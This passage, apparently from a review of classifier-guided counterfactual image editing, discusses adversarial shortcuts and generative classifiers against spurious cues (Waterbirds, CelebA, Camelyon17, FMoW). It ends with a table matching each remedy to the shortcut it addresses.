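Because the method doesn't search over pixels, it has little chance to build up a faint pattern. It also makes about 64 edits per second, compared with 3 for FastDiME and 0.02 for ACE and SCE.

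The measured gain against adversarial changes is mixed, however. Bender and Morik measure the share of all edits that both the classifier and a freshly trained copy accept. On the synthetic squares, this was 17.5% for their method, 36.0% for SCE, 6.5% for FastDiME, 6.0% for DiME and 0.0% for ACE. SCE also ranked above the older editors the year before, but its share on squares was then 96%, in a closely related experiment with a different classifier and training set.

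### A generative classifier as the guide

All the remedies so far keep a classifier that learned to predict the label from the image, and most of them leave its visible shortcuts in place. A generative classifier learns the reverse, how images with each label look, and applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, build a generative classifier from a diffusion model that takes the label as input. To classify an image, they add noise to it, use the model to predict the noise under each possible label, and choose the label with the lowest average error.

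They compared it with ordinary classifiers and three methods designed to counter spurious cues. The table gives accuracy on images where the cue is misleading, which are either one group of images or images from a new source.

| Collection | Misleading cue | Ordinary classifier | Best of the three other methods | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water background | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
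| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW satellite images | Region and year | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. Once an ordinary classifier can label most of the photographs from the background, its loss is close to zero, so further training teaches it little about the bird. A generative model is trained to model both the bird and the background in every image. In a text classification task, Li and colleagues found, as expected, that the ordinary classifier's gradients on typical examples soon vanished while the generative classifier's did not.

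The advantage depends on the data. When Li and colleagues made the genuine feature in a toy problem vary more within each class, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression, both on data like the training set and on data where the cue was misleading. An attribute that looks different in every patient may therefore be a poor candidate for this approach. On CelebA, the generative classifier was also slightly less accurate overall, at 91.2% compared with 92.4%.

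These benchmarks test classification of existing images, so they don't show how well a generative classifier's gradient would guide an image editor. Li and colleagues call the computation required "impractically high" even for classification. With two labels and 100 noise samples, classifying one image takes 200 passes through the diffusion model. Guidance would require those passes, and the gradients, at every denoising step.

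Classifier-free guidance is an indirect remedy. It steers generation using the difference between the model's conditional and unconditional predictions, which acts as the gradient of an implicit generative classifier. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, it still amplified attributes that the edit was not meant to change, so better classification under misleading cues doesn't guarantee better edits.

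The computation a generative classifier requires matters less if it serves as a separate evaluator, because it then has to judge each finished image only once. It could be useful in that role because it learns differently from the usual guiding predictor, but its error rates on edited images would still need measuring.

### Which remedy for which shortcut

The table also includes the remedies from earlier sections. Its last column counts only judgements by something other than the guiding predictor.

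| Remedy | Shortcut it addresses | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained classifier | Invisible patterns, mainly in the noisier steps | Weak: Väth and colleagues' evaluators accepted 5–30% of images |
| Random augmentation | Invisible patterns that a shift or resize disrupts | Moderate: a larger CLIP model gave higher scores, but Shen and colleagues changed the step size too |
| Moving average | Gradients that change direction from step to step | Class FID improved greatly on synthetic balls and less on faces; no separate classifier |
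| ACE's diffusion filter | Fine patterns that denoising removes | Varies: Bender and colleagues' judge accepted 29–100% of successful edits |
| SCE's smooth copy with a diffusion filter | Invisible patterns, including those in realistic images | Good, with a related judge: 64–100% of successful edits, and more useful images for repairing classifiers |
| Editing encoder vectors | Patterns assembled from pixel gradients | Limited: 17.5% of all edits on synthetic squares |
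| Generative classifier | Visible cues that accompany the label | Good on real images; Li and colleagues' benchmarks include no guided images |
| Adversarially robust classifier | Invisible patterns | Good: Väth and colleagues' evaluators accepted 65–76% of images |
| Cone projection | Invisible patterns, when the classifier must stay | Moderate: 36–64% for three ordinary classifiers, partly due to the robust classifier's own features |
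| Soft labels | Amplification during fine-tuning | Good: an existing public network no longer showed a shift in race features |
| Factored guidance | Amplification under classifier-free guidance | Good on faces: a classifier not used for generation found little amplification |
| GARDO | Gaps in a reward model | Moderate: metrics not used in training improved, but its auxiliary models can miss damage |
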